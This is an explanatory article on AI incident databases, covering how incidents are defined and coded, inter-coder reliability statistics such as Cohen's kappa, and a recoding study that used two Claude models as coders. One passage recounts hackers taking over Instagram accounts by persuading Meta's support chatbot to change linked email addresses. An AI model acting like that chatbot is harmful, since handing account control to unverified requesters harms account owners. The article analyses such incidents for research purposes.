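# The reliability of coding in AI incident databases and what the data can support as evidence

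## What AI incident databases record and how agreement between coders is measured

AI incident databases are public collections of events in which an AI system played a part in harm, such as when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, police jail the wrong woman after a facial recognition match, or a thief uses a cloned voice to empty someone's savings account. Their founders took the idea from aviation and computer security, where engineers have long shared lists of failures so that others can avoid repeating them. Editors or software condense news stories and public documents into short records. People or language models then label each record with fields such as developer, sector, type of harm and severity, and researchers, journalists and governments count the labels. Those counts depend on how someone interpreted a news story, so it matters whether a second reader would have chosen the same labels.

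### Three databases and their definitions

The Responsible AI Collaborative, which Sean McGregor directs, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a report, meaning one source document such as an article or a court filing. Human editors review it and either attach it to an existing incident record or open a new one. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to McGregor (2026) in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. There are fewer records than reports, since one event often draws several reports. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, announced 148 new records for May to July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618, and by September the AIID front page showed Incident 1677. Two years earlier there were a little over 750 records, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The highest incident number can exceed the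 number of records, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) describes its repository as an independent, open initiative in the public interest. Anyone can submit an incident, and AIAAIC reviews submissions before publishing them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that the repository held 905 incidents in May 2024, while the AIID held 657 on the same day. AIAAIC reserves its harm data for premium members, which makes it harder for outsiders to check those labels.

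Software compiles the third database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, publishes it, and the OECD's expert group on AI incidents develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and passes on the groups with AI tags. Language models then pick out the incidents and hazards and fill in the fields. In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the AIID's number. Some of the difference comes from duplicate records. On 4 December, for example, the list had two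 records for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, one with a harm type and one without.

The definitions also differ, chiefly over events that end without harm. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (AIID) (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. For an event to count as near harm, the system must have helped start a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone, and something outside the system must have stopped it. A flailing robot counts if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if it detects the fault and shuts itself down. In Incident 1374, an example of near harm, an apparently AI-generated sepsis alert prompted fluids that may have been wrong for a dialysis patient, and a clinician intervened. Editors classify hazards, such as a security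 flaw that nobody has yet exploited, as "issues" rather than incidents.

The OECD defines an incident as an event that has caused harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is a hazard, and near harm has no category of its own. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) classes both this definition and the EU AI Act's as based on realised harm. But AIM shows incidents and hazards in a single list, and a general warning can qualify as a hazard. One hazard record, dated 5 December 2026 and given the harm type "Physical (death)", concerns a warning by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction. AIID editors would normally reject the same article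 because their guide excludes forecasts without an event. Anyone who counts deaths in AIM without first removing the hazards will include this record.

AIAAIC has the broadest scope. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition, which covers any sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis and "causes or potentially causes harm". The repository also collects controversies. Agarwal and Nene examined six of its 2024 entries and judged that three might not count as incidents, depending on the definition. One of the three, about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions, does not meet the OECD's definition. They also found that the AIID and AIAAIC shared only six fields: identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. A researcher who wants to pool the two databases by sector or harm therefore has to recode the records.

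### One scam, from the news to the coded fields

In Miaoli, Taiwan, a romance scammer sent an 81-year-old man fake photographs and asked him for money towards a funeral. Bank staff and police recognised the pictures as AI-generated and stepped in before he lost anything. AIM picked up the story from the news, and its software wrote a title, a four-sentence summary and a set of labels for a record dated 5 December 2026. The software labelled the industry as financial and insurance services, the affected stakeholders as the general public, the harm type as economic or property, and the AI system's task as content generation. The record also labels the event as an incident rather than a hazard.

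That last label is the most doubtful, because nobody lost money and the OECD defines an incident as involving harm that occurred. AIM prints a machine-written reason beside each record. The reason given here is that AI played a direct role in the attempt, even though the harm was "narrowly averted". On a plain reading of the OECD's definition, the event looks more like a hazard, unless the coder finds some other harm, such as distress, which the record does not mention. The event is an incident in both databases, but only the AIID has a written rule that makes near harm an incident. Atherton and McGregor illustrate near harm with almost the same story, in which a bank employee stops a transfer after a voice-cloning scam.

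The other fields also require judgment. The scam is listed under "financial and insurance services", presumably because a bank stopped it, though no bank used the AI system and the man was a private individual. A day earlier, AIM's software had put a record on voice-cloning fraud in Brazil under "digital security". Either choice is defensible, but it affects the count of incidents in the financial sector. The label "general public" is also broad for one elderly man. An AIID editor would look for the narrowest class that fits, such as "elderly scam victims", name scammers as the deployer, and leave the developer blank unless a source identified the image tool.

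The date of an incident can also be ambiguous. AIID editors use the date of the harmful event where they can find it and the publication date only as a last resort. But a romance scam may run for weeks, and the event could be the first fake photograph or the visit to the bank. Even the conclusion that AI was involved depends on how bank staff and police interpreted some pictures.

In each of these cases, the codebook, which is the set of written rules for a field, leaves room for two careful people to differ. The AIID's founders expected that reasonable people might classify the same incident differently, so the database holds several classification schemes side by side. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of those schemes to the whole database.

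### What never becomes a record

The Miaoli case also had to get a long way before any coder saw it. An event has to pass six filters to become a record:

1. Detection: someone notices that harm has happened, or nearly has.
2. Attribution: someone connects it to an AI system.
3. Recording: someone writes it down, in a police file, a complaint or a hospital log.
4. Disclosure: the written account becomes public.
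5. Capture: an editor, a submitter or a piece of software finds the public account.
6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition.

Bank staff got the Miaoli scam through the first two. If the man had paid and never learned that the photographs were synthetic, the event might have been recorded as an ordinary fraud, or not at all. Detection is patchy even inside technology companies. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

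Incidents that officials already know about can be missing from public databases because the reports are not disclosed. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that the EU AI Act obliges companies to report serious incidents to authorities but gives those authorities no mandate to publish the reports. California's and New York's laws don't require public disclosure either.

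Which incidents a database records depends on who is looking and where. When Agarwal and Nene checked the AIID in 2024, four named people had submitted about half of its incidents. In the *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026, Atherton explains that he had been searching news and fact-checking sites in Southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed. Of that quarter's 109 new records, the largest group was synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud, with 22. At least nine of those 22 come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and several concern events from 2023 or 2024. The number of Balkan deepfake scams in the batch therefore partly reflects an editor's search, and isn't enough to show a wave of such scams in early 2026.

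The filters also skew the data in a consistent direction. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that databases built on news over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse harms. They add that a raw incident count combines at least three factors: how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the systems (exposure), and how often that use causes harm.

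This selection problem is separate from the coding problem. Even if every record in the AIID were labelled correctly, the share of scams among the records would still not be the share of scams among AI harms in the world. Careless labelling, in turn, could make the shares badly wrong even in a complete register of AI harms. Addressing the selection problem requires outside information, such as surveys or usage figures, while a coding problem shows up when a second person labels the same records without seeing the first person's answers.

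### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently independent coders, or one coder on repeated tries, give the same value, and validity is how closely that value matches what happened. Two coders who read the same article about Miaoli will probably both mark the images as AI-generated because the article says so. If the images were real photographs stolen from a stranger's profile, the coders would agree but both be wrong. Similarly, a language model that returns the same label every time it reads a record is reliable, but the label may still be wrong.

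When a field has one right answer, poor reliability limits validity, because if two coders differ, at least one of them is wrong. High reliability, however, does not guarantee any level of validity. Validity is also much harder to test than reliability using the database alone, because the AIID records allegations without independently adjudicating every claim, and the OECD does not verify the news it draws on. A researcher can check a label against the article, but checking it against the event requires a better source, such as a court finding or a crash investigation.

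Coders often discuss their disagreements and settle on a consensus label. Agreement after that discussion is 100% by construction, so the useful reliability figure is the agreement measured before it.

### Percent agreement, kappa and the trouble with rare harms

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of records to which both coders gave the same value. Its weakness is that it includes agreement by chance. Two people who tossed coins to decide whether each incident involved physical harm would agree about half the time.

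In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected by chance if each coder answered at random but kept their own overall rate of yes and no. Kappa divides the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance (P_o − P_e) by the most it could exceed chance (1 − P_e). It is 1 when the coders always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

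Suppose two coders each mark the same 100 incidents for physical harm. Both write yes for 40 and both write no for 45, so they agree on 85. Only the first coder writes yes for another 10, and only the second does for the remaining 5. The first coder therefore writes yes 50 times and the second 45 times, so chance alone would give a joint yes in 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of cases and a joint no in 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5%. The agreement expected by chance, P_e, is the sum of these, 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

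Now suppose physical harm is rare, as it would be in a batch made up mostly of deepfakes and faulty legal filings. Both coders answer yes for only 2 incidents and no for 83, with the same 10 and 5 disagreements. Agreement is still 85%, but the first coder now says yes to 12% of incidents and the second to 7%. If they assigned those answers at random, their expected agreement would be 0.12 × 0.07 + 0.88 × 0.93 = 0.827, or almost 83%. Their actual agreement is only 2.3 points higher, so kappa falls to 0.023 / 0.173, or about 0.13.

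| | Physical harm common | Physical harm rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark yes | 40 | 2 |
| Both coders mark no | 45 | 83 |
| Only the first marks yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second marks yes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 50% | 82.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some treat it as a defect of the statistic. They object that kappa unrealistically assumes coders guess on every record, when most of the 83 records that both coders marked "no" were probably easy cases that they read correctly. Kilem Gwet's AC1, published in 2008, keeps kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that coders guess only on the hard records, and for a yes/no field estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the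 average share of yes answers. In the example where yes answers are rare, π is 0.095, so chance agreement drops to 0.17 and AC1 is 0.82.

AC1 avoids the paradox, but it is higher in the rare case than in the common one (0.82 against 0.70), even though the coders agree much less on which incidents involved physical harm. In the common case, at least one coder marked 55 incidents as physical harm, and both marked 40 of those. In the rare case, at least one coder marked 17, and both marked 2. A user who wants a list of physical harm incidents would get a different list from each coder in the rare case, and a low kappa would show this problem. AC1 is a fairer summary for someone who mainly cares whether the coders can recognise the absence of harm. A study of a rare label should publish the full table of counts so that readers can calculate either statistic.

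The problem comes up often with incident data because many fields accept several values at once. A record can involve economic harm, psychological harm and a rights violation together, but basic kappa needs exactly one value from each coder. Researchers usually turn each value into its own yes/no question, and most of these questions then have few yeses. Small samples make the problem worse. With 100 records, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.84 for the kappa of 0.70, and from about −0.12 to 0.39 for the kappa of 0.13.

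### Ordered scales, several coders and the usual thresholds

Severity is an ordered scale, but plain kappa counts a disagreement between "minor" and "moderate" the same as one between "minor" and "fatal". Weighted kappa gives more weight to disagreements that are further apart on the scale. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. A two-step gap counts twice as much as a one-step gap with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights.

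The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. Suppose two coders rate 100 incidents on a three-step scale. They agree on 30 at the lowest step, 30 at the middle and 20 at the top, and the other 20 are one-step disagreements, spread evenly. For these same labels, plain kappa is 0.69, linear weighted kappa is 0.76 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.83. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret without its weighting scheme, and it is not directly comparable with a plain kappa from another study.

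Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders who have both labelled every record. Projects with volunteers or several language models rarely meet these conditions, so many researchers use Krippendorff's alpha for them. Alpha is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of coders, allows for skipped records, and can give more weight to larger disagreements in ordered or numerical fields. Alpha estimates chance from all the coders' pooled answers, whereas kappa uses each coder's own label rates. With two coders and no skipped records, this difference is tiny. Like kappa, alpha drops for rare labels.

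The threshold for acceptable agreement is a matter of custom. The most cited scale comes from Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 labelled kappas of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They themselves called the divisions arbitrary. Mary McHugh, writing for health researchers in 2012, thought the scale too lenient and called 0.60 to 0.79 only moderate. Krippendorff asks for an alpha of at least 0.80, but accepts values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The 0.70 in the first example is therefore substantial agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, moderate on McHugh's, and enough only for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

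The cutoffs at 0.60 and 0.80 have no mathematical basis. How much disagreement is tolerable depends on how the label is used. A label that helps a reader find similar cases can be less reliable than one that ranks companies by the harm they have caused. Kappa also falls as a label gets rarer, so coders of unchanged skill can drop from "substantial" to "slight" agreement because the next batch of incidents has fewer injuries.

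## Developer and deployer in the AI Incident Database, and an independent recoding

The AIID records who built an AI system in its developer field and who used it in its deployer field. People use these fields to find out which companies have the most incidents. News stories usually name a company, but editors still have to decide whether hackers "deployed" the chatbot they tricked, and what to write when nobody knows which image generator a scammer used. The AIID published new rules for such decisions in October 2026. A month later, researchers released a recoding of incidents from the AIID and two other databases under different definitions.

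### How editors fill the four fields

The current rules are in Version 2 of the guide by Atherton and McGregor, dated 1 October 2026. Editors fill four fields: developer, deployer, harmed or nearly harmed parties, and implicated systems. The developer is whoever created, trained, supplied or materially built the technology. The deployer is whoever selected, operated, implemented, authorised or intentionally used it in the event, so a deployer can be a hospital, a private user or an attacker. Harmed parties can be people, institutions or interests such as privacy. Editors list products, models and general types of system under implicated systems.

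All four fields draw on one shared list of names, which the AIID calls entities. Entities include Google, ChatGPT, "scammers" and "courts". An entity's role in an incident depends on which field the editor puts it in, so a product can end up in the developer field by mistake.

Editors normally give each actor two tags, one specific and one general. For example, they pair Waymo LLC with "automated driving system developers" and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell with "law firms". The general tag helps readers find comparable cases, but it makes counting harder. The AIID's *Large language model developers* page has its own list of incidents, like a company's page, and some of those records also list OpenAI. A chart of the most frequent developers made directly from the field would therefore rank OpenAI against a category that includes it.

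Editors may not guess the developer, and Atherton and McGregor specifically rule out inferring it from a system's visual style or from which product is most widely used. When the sources identify only a role, the editor uses a class such as "scammers" or "chatbot developers", and when even the role is uncertain, adds no specific name. This keeps false accusations out of the database, but it affects some companies' counts more than others. Reporters can usually identify the make of a crashed car but often can't tell which program made a fake photograph. The maker of a popular image generator may therefore have far fewer incidents in the database than its product was involved in.

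Many older records have an "Unknown" tag where a name should be. The AI Incident Database page for that tag lists a reportedly AI-generated photo of a job queue in Tanzania alongside a driverless train crash in Delhi, though the two have only a missing name in common. Another tag, *Unknown malicious actors*, covers the operators of a bot that used OpenAI's software to write spam for website contact forms. Atherton and McGregor list generic "Unknown" tags as the first thing to audit. Editors should replace these tags with a role that the sources support or remove them.

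The guide applies to new work by default, but broad changes to old records are supposed to wait for a planned clean-up, so the database currently mixes old and new conventions. If "Unknown" tags are counted as a measure of missing information, the count will fall as editors work through the backlog, even if nobody has identified any more scammers.

### How a company's count changes without a new incident

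In October 2022 a Google Home Mini speaker reportedly read a racial slur aloud from a song title. The AIID's *Incident 383* lists "Google Home" as both developer and deployer. Under Version 2, the speaker belongs under implicated systems and the company in the actor fields. One of the attached articles is about Google's apology, so an editor would have good grounds for adding the company. Doing so now would raise Google's count by one for a 2022 incident.

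The same correction can have a different effect in other incidents. The AIID's *Google* page lists the products Gmail and Outlook as deployers in Incident 83, which is about biased spam filters. Google is already tagged in that incident, so replacing Gmail with Google would not change Google's total, though it might add one to its count as deployer. The AIID's *Google AI* page lists ChatGPT as a developer in Incident 609. Moving ChatGPT to implicated systems and listing OpenAI as the developer instead would add an incident to OpenAI's total.

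Merging duplicate entities also changes the counts. An editor picks one entity to keep and one to delete, and the software rewrites every reference to the deleted one and redirects its page. Suppose a company has 40 incidents under one spelling and 12 under another, with 5 incidents listed under both. After a merge, its page shows 47. The merge tool suggests pairs with similar names, but Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to rely on similarity alone, because the ordinary interface has no way to undo a merge. Spelling variants, abbreviations and translations should be merged, but a parent company should stay separate from its subsidiary, and a company from its product.

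The last rule matters for large corporate groups. The AIID treats "Google", "Google AI" and "Google DeepMind" as separate entities, so a researcher who wants a total for the whole group has to combine the lists and remove the overlaps.

| Change | Effect on Google's count |
|---|---|
| Replace Google Home with Google in Incident 383 | One more incident |
| Replace Gmail with Google in Incident 83 | Same total, but possibly one more as deployer |
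| Merge "Google AI" into "Google" | One more for each record that has only "Google AI"; no change for Incidents 609 and 1205, which have both |
| Add Google DeepMind's incidents | More incidents, but only in a researcher's own total, since editors keep subsidiaries separate |

A company's page also includes incidents in which it wasn't at fault. The database lists Google as a harmed party in Incident 1534, about a network that the company accused of using its Gemini chatbot to build phishing sites. In Incident 839, scammers impersonated a Google representative on the phone, and the database lists Google under implicated systems. A count of every incident on the page would include both.

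Atherton and McGregor caution against treating a high count as a measure of a company's culpability or relative safety. They write that a high count may reflect a broad range of products, a reused class tag, past overtagging or a later clean-up. They also advise researchers to note the date they accessed the data, because merges and renamed entities can change totals even when nothing new has happened. Their guide doesn't report how often two editors working independently would choose the same developer or deployer. Without that figure, nobody can say how much of the difference between two companies' counts comes from editors making different choices.

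Researchers who use these fields often clean them first, and their choices affect the results. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 AIID incidents downloaded in March 2025. They found that the developer and deployer were the same party in almost 45% of them, and that neither was known in 9.4%, four-fifths of which involved deepfakes. For these figures, they counted a deployer tagged "unknown-hacker" as unknown. Under Version 2, an editor would probably write "hackers", and a researcher might then count the deployer as known.

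The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which also uses AIID data, lists no known developer for almost half of reported incidents. This is compatible with Richards and colleagues' 9.4%, because the tracker counts every incident with a missing developer, while the 9.4% covers only those in which the deployer is missing too. But someone could quote the 9.4% to argue that AI harms are usually traceable, or the tracker's figure to argue that they usually aren't.

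### A recoding of 9,001 incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems go on to cause. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in public filings. To compare those warnings with actual incidents, the researchers had to identify the company behind each incident, and they decided not to rely on the databases' own actor fields.

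They took records from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor in early September 2026. After screening the OECD's records for actual harm, they grouped records that described the same event. A program first grouped records with similar text and dates within 45 days of each other, and a language model then divided each group into separate incidents. They told the model to keep records separate when in doubt, because wrongly merging two incidents erases one, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. This produced 9,001 incidents since January 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the OECD's monitor alone.

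Two Anthropic language models then coded the incidents. Claude Opus 5.5 (Coder A) coded all of them, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Coder B) independently coded a fixed 10% sample, or about 900 incidents. For each incident, the model received the database records and the full text of the linked articles. It had to support every label with a word-for-word quotation, and a label was void if its quotation did not appear in that material. If no passage supported a value, the model had to write "unknown" instead of drawing on general knowledge. The AIID has a similar rule against guessing the developer.

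The definitions came from the EU AI Act. A provider, roughly what the AIID calls a developer, develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system "under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. These definitions give different answers from the AIID's in several common situations.

| Situation | AIID guide, Version 2 | Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook |
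|---|---|---|
| Unidentified scammers use a voice-cloning tool | Deployer: "scammers" | Deployer: unknown |
| Hackers trick a company's chatbot | Both the company and the hackers can be deployers | Deployer: the company; the hackers count as third parties who misused the system |
| Someone makes a deepfake of an ex-partner out of revenge | That person, or a class such as "deepfake creators", is the deployer | Personal use, so no deployer |
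| Researchers test a product that is already on sale | No specific rule | Deployer: the researchers |
| A company builds its product on another company's model | Both can be developers | The model's maker is an "upstream provider", in a separate field |

The codebook also assigns brands and subsidiaries to the company that owned them at the time. DeepMind's incidents therefore count towards Alphabet, Google's parent company, whereas the AIID keeps them on a separate page. The two datasets would give Alphabet different totals even if no coder made a mistake.

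### Two incidents with different deployers

In spring 2026, hackers took over well-known Instagram accounts, reportedly including one belonging to the Obama White House, by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the email addresses linked to them. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* gives the hackers' own account of the method. The AIID's *Incident 1510* lists three deployers: Meta, Instagram and "hackers". Meta operated the chatbot and the hackers intentionally used it, so both fit the guide's definition. Instagram is a Meta product and is also listed under implicated systems. The developer field also has three entries, Meta and two class tags. Counting tags instead of incidents would therefore give six actors for a case that involved one company and the hackers.

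Allmendinger and colleagues code Meta as both provider and deployer and leave the hackers out of the actor fields. The chatbot was under Meta's authority throughout, and the hackers exploited it. This coding makes more sense for a reader asking who should have secured the system. The AIID lists the hackers as deployers, which is more useful to a reader who wants to find all the cases in which hackers used an AI system. Neither coding is a mistake, but a table of incidents by deployer would have a row for hackers in the AIID and not in the recoded dataset.

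The two records also differ on the incident's date. The AIID gives 31 May 2026, marked as approximate, while Allmendinger and colleagues found that the harm began on 17 April. In a quarterly report filed on 30 April, Meta changed a warning that its AI projects "may introduce" new vulnerabilities to say that they "have introduced" them. Meta made this change after the attacks had started if the April date is right, but a month before them if the May date is right. Across the incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues had both dates, the database's date was a median of 117 days after the harm began.

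The other example is a study of speech recognition. In 2020, Stanford researchers ran recordings of Black and white speakers through software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The AIID's *Incident 102* lists the five companies as both developers and deployers, and lists the researchers as neither. Allmendinger and colleagues code the companies as the providers and the Stanford researchers as the deployer, because under their codebook, researchers who test a product already on the market are deploying it.

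Coding the researchers as the deployer follows from the rule, but it would look odd in a ranking. They exposed the problem, and a reader who took "deployer" to mean "responsible party" would blame them for it. The AIID's version also has a weakness, because the error rates in the record come from the researchers' test. The companies did offer their software to the public, but the harm to ordinary users has to be inferred. Under the current guide, an editor might not accept the study as an incident, since a statistical disparity without identifiable events is normally an "issue".

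The choice also affects one of Allmendinger and colleagues' findings. They report that companies had already warned investors about the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents in which they provided the system, 38% in which they both provided and deployed it, and 24% in which they only deployed it. In the speech-recognition case, the five companies count only as providers, because the researchers count as the deployer. Under the AIID's labels, the incident would move to the middle group. One case makes little difference, but the codebook treats every test of a product on the market this way, so part of the gap between the groups could depend on the definition.

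### How far the coders agreed

Allmendinger and colleagues compared the two models three times and reported the range of kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, for each field.

| Field | What the coder decides | Cohen's kappa over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Who made the system available | 0.86–0.92 |
| Risk type | Which of 24 kinds of risk led to harm | 0.88–0.90 |
| AI subject | Whether the harm fell on a person, a group, an organisation, society or nature | 0.76–0.83 |
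| Impact layer | Whether the harm arose in the system itself, in people's use of it or in society more widely | 0.73–0.80 |
| Deployer | Who used the system under their authority | 0.66–0.84 |

The models identified the provider fairly consistently in every run, but they were much less consistent about the deployer. The best result for the deployer was good, but the worst, 0.66, is just below the minimum Krippendorff accepts even for tentative conclusions. Every run used the same sample of incidents, so the spread must come from the models' answers or from some change in how the researchers ran the models.

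The difference between the two fields is plausible. An article about a chatbot usually names the product, which is usually enough to identify the provider. To identify the deployer, a coder has to work out who controlled the system, whether the use was private, and whether a special rule applies, such as the one for researchers. Most of the codebook's rules on actors deal with such questions.

A kappa of 0.66 can't be converted into a rate of disagreement without knowing how often the coders would agree by chance, which the researchers don't report. If chance agreement were 30%, the two models would have named different deployers in about 24% of the incidents in the worst run and 11% in the best. The researchers settled disagreements by hand, but only the sample had a second coder. At those rates, Coder B would have named a different deployer from Coder A in roughly 900 to 1,900 of the other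 8,100 or so incidents. Coder A would have been right in some of those cases, but nobody has checked which.

Allmendinger and colleagues also don't explain how they scored partial matches. If one model wrote "Meta" and the other wrote "Meta and hackers", they might have counted the answers as a disagreement or as half right. Incidents often have several deployers, so the scoring rule could change the figure noticeably.

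These kappas may overstate the reliability of the labels. Both coders are Claude models, and models built in similar ways may misread the same sentence in the same way. They also worked from the same material, which included the databases' own actor fields. Under the codebook, the models were supposed to check those fields, not copy them, but if both relied on the AIID's tags anyway, they would agree more often without reading the articles more accurately. A second coder from another company, working without the tags, would be a stricter test.

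In the Meta case, Allmendinger and colleagues print the machine-written summary from the OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) as the basis for the risk type. If such a summary contains an error, both coders start with that error, though they can correct it by reading the linked articles carefully.

The kappas could also understate the quality of the published labels, because Coder A made those labels and Coder B, the smaller model, may have caused most of the disagreements.

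On 100 incidents, Coder A and a human coder reached a kappa of 0.92, as high as the best result between the two models in any field. But this figure is pooled across all the labels, so strong agreement on risk type could hide weak agreement on deployer. Suppose the person and the model each filled in five fields per incident, making 500 pairs of labels, and would have agreed on 20% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.92 would then mean 32 disagreements. If 20 of those were about the deployer, agreement in that field would be 80%, and with chance agreement of 30% there, its kappa would be about 0.71.

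Publishing the results of the human check for each field would be easy and would answer the question. It would also help to know whether the person saw Coder A's answers first. Allmendinger and colleagues say that their human coder worked blind on a random sample of 100 passages from company filings (kappa 0.89), but they don't say whether the check on the incidents was blind. Only one person did the check, so we don't know how often two people would agree using this codebook.

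The required quotations let a reader trace a label back to an article, which is an advantage over the AIID's tags. But coders can agree on a wrong label, and some of the agreement only shows that the rules are clear. Two coders who have been told that researchers are deployers will agree about Stanford whether or not the rule is sensible. These kappas are evidence about the reliability of Allmendinger and colleagues' own labels, not of the AIID's fields. Testing the AIID's fields would require comparing the editors' tags with a second set made independently under the AIID's own guide.

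### Incidents with no named actor

Coders can't name a company that the sources don't mention, however consistent they are. This matters most for misuse, which in this dataset includes scams, deepfakes of real people, propaganda and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Misuse accounts for 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents, or 43%. In 1,706 of these, the sources identify neither the people who used the system nor the company that made it. The Miaoli romance scam would probably be one of them, since the record identifies neither the scammer nor the image tool.

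To compare incidents with company filings, Allmendinger and colleagues could keep only the 2,230 incidents that involved a company registered with the SEC. Of these, 1,901 had filings from both before and after the event. Misuse makes up just 8% of the 1,901, or roughly 150 incidents. As the sample narrowed, the share of incidents caused by failures and limitations of the AI system itself rose from 13% to 30%.

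Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the fall in misuse to missing actors, but these seem to explain less than half of it. Removing the 1,706 misuse incidents with no named actor leaves 2,122 among 7,295 incidents, or 29%. If other kinds of incident also lack named actors, removing those too would make the share of misuse higher. The rest of the drop, from at least 29% to 8%, comes from incidents whose named actor lacks the necessary SEC filings, such as a private company, a government or a fraudster. Better coding of the sources would not change these cases, because the actor is already known.

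This affects how to read the study's main result, that half of the 1,901 matched incidents involved a type of risk the company had not disclosed before the event or in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. The result is therefore good evidence about how a few large listed companies describe their risks, but weak evidence about AI harms in general, where misuse is more than five times as common.

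Within that narrower group, the result depends little on the unstable deployer field. An incident counts as a company's if the company provided or deployed the system, so confusing the two roles makes no difference as long as the company is named. Allmendinger and colleagues also tried counting companies that had supplied only a component, such as the language model inside another firm's product. This added 53 incidents and changed the undisclosed share from 50.0% to 50.1%.

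A ranking of AI companies would be much less secure. OpenAI is linked to more incidents in the full dataset than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. But it had no filings to compare, so the matched set includes its incidents only if a listed company was also involved.

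## Harm type and cause of failure coded by hand

Besides identifying the company, coders have to decide what kind of harm occurred and what went wrong. AIID editors leave much of this to outside researchers, who use their own taxonomies. Several groups had two or more people label the same incidents, but few have published how often those people agreed.

### CSET's test for AI harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, ran one of the larger projects. CSET labelled nearly 300 AIID incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and has since stopped. Its annotators had to decide whether each incident was an "AI harm" at all. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set out the four elements it must have:

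1. an entity, such as a person, a company or a place, that experienced
2. harm, or a situation that could reasonably have led to harm, with
3. a direct link to the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

Some incidents in the AIID fail this test. The crash of a driverless train in Delhi fails on the third element because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check, and the train's AI did not contribute to the crash. A formula that hospitals used for decades to estimate kidney function underestimated the risk to Black patients, but it fails on the fourth element because CSET's definition of AI excludes statistical and rule-based formulas.

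Some counts fall sharply when only incidents that meet CSET's definition are counted. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show the labels both for all annotated incidents and for those that meet the definition. Education falls from 15 incidents to 6, and transportation and storage from 28 to 21. Education therefore has about half as many incidents as transportation and storage in the first chart, but less than a third as many in the second.

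Hoffmann and Frase also divide harm into tangible and intangible. An outsider can observe and verify tangible harm, such as an injury, a loss of income or a damaged car. Intangible harm, such as distress or discrimination, usually can't be observed directly. The annotators were most consistent about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the action. Some people would call this a disappointment, and others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

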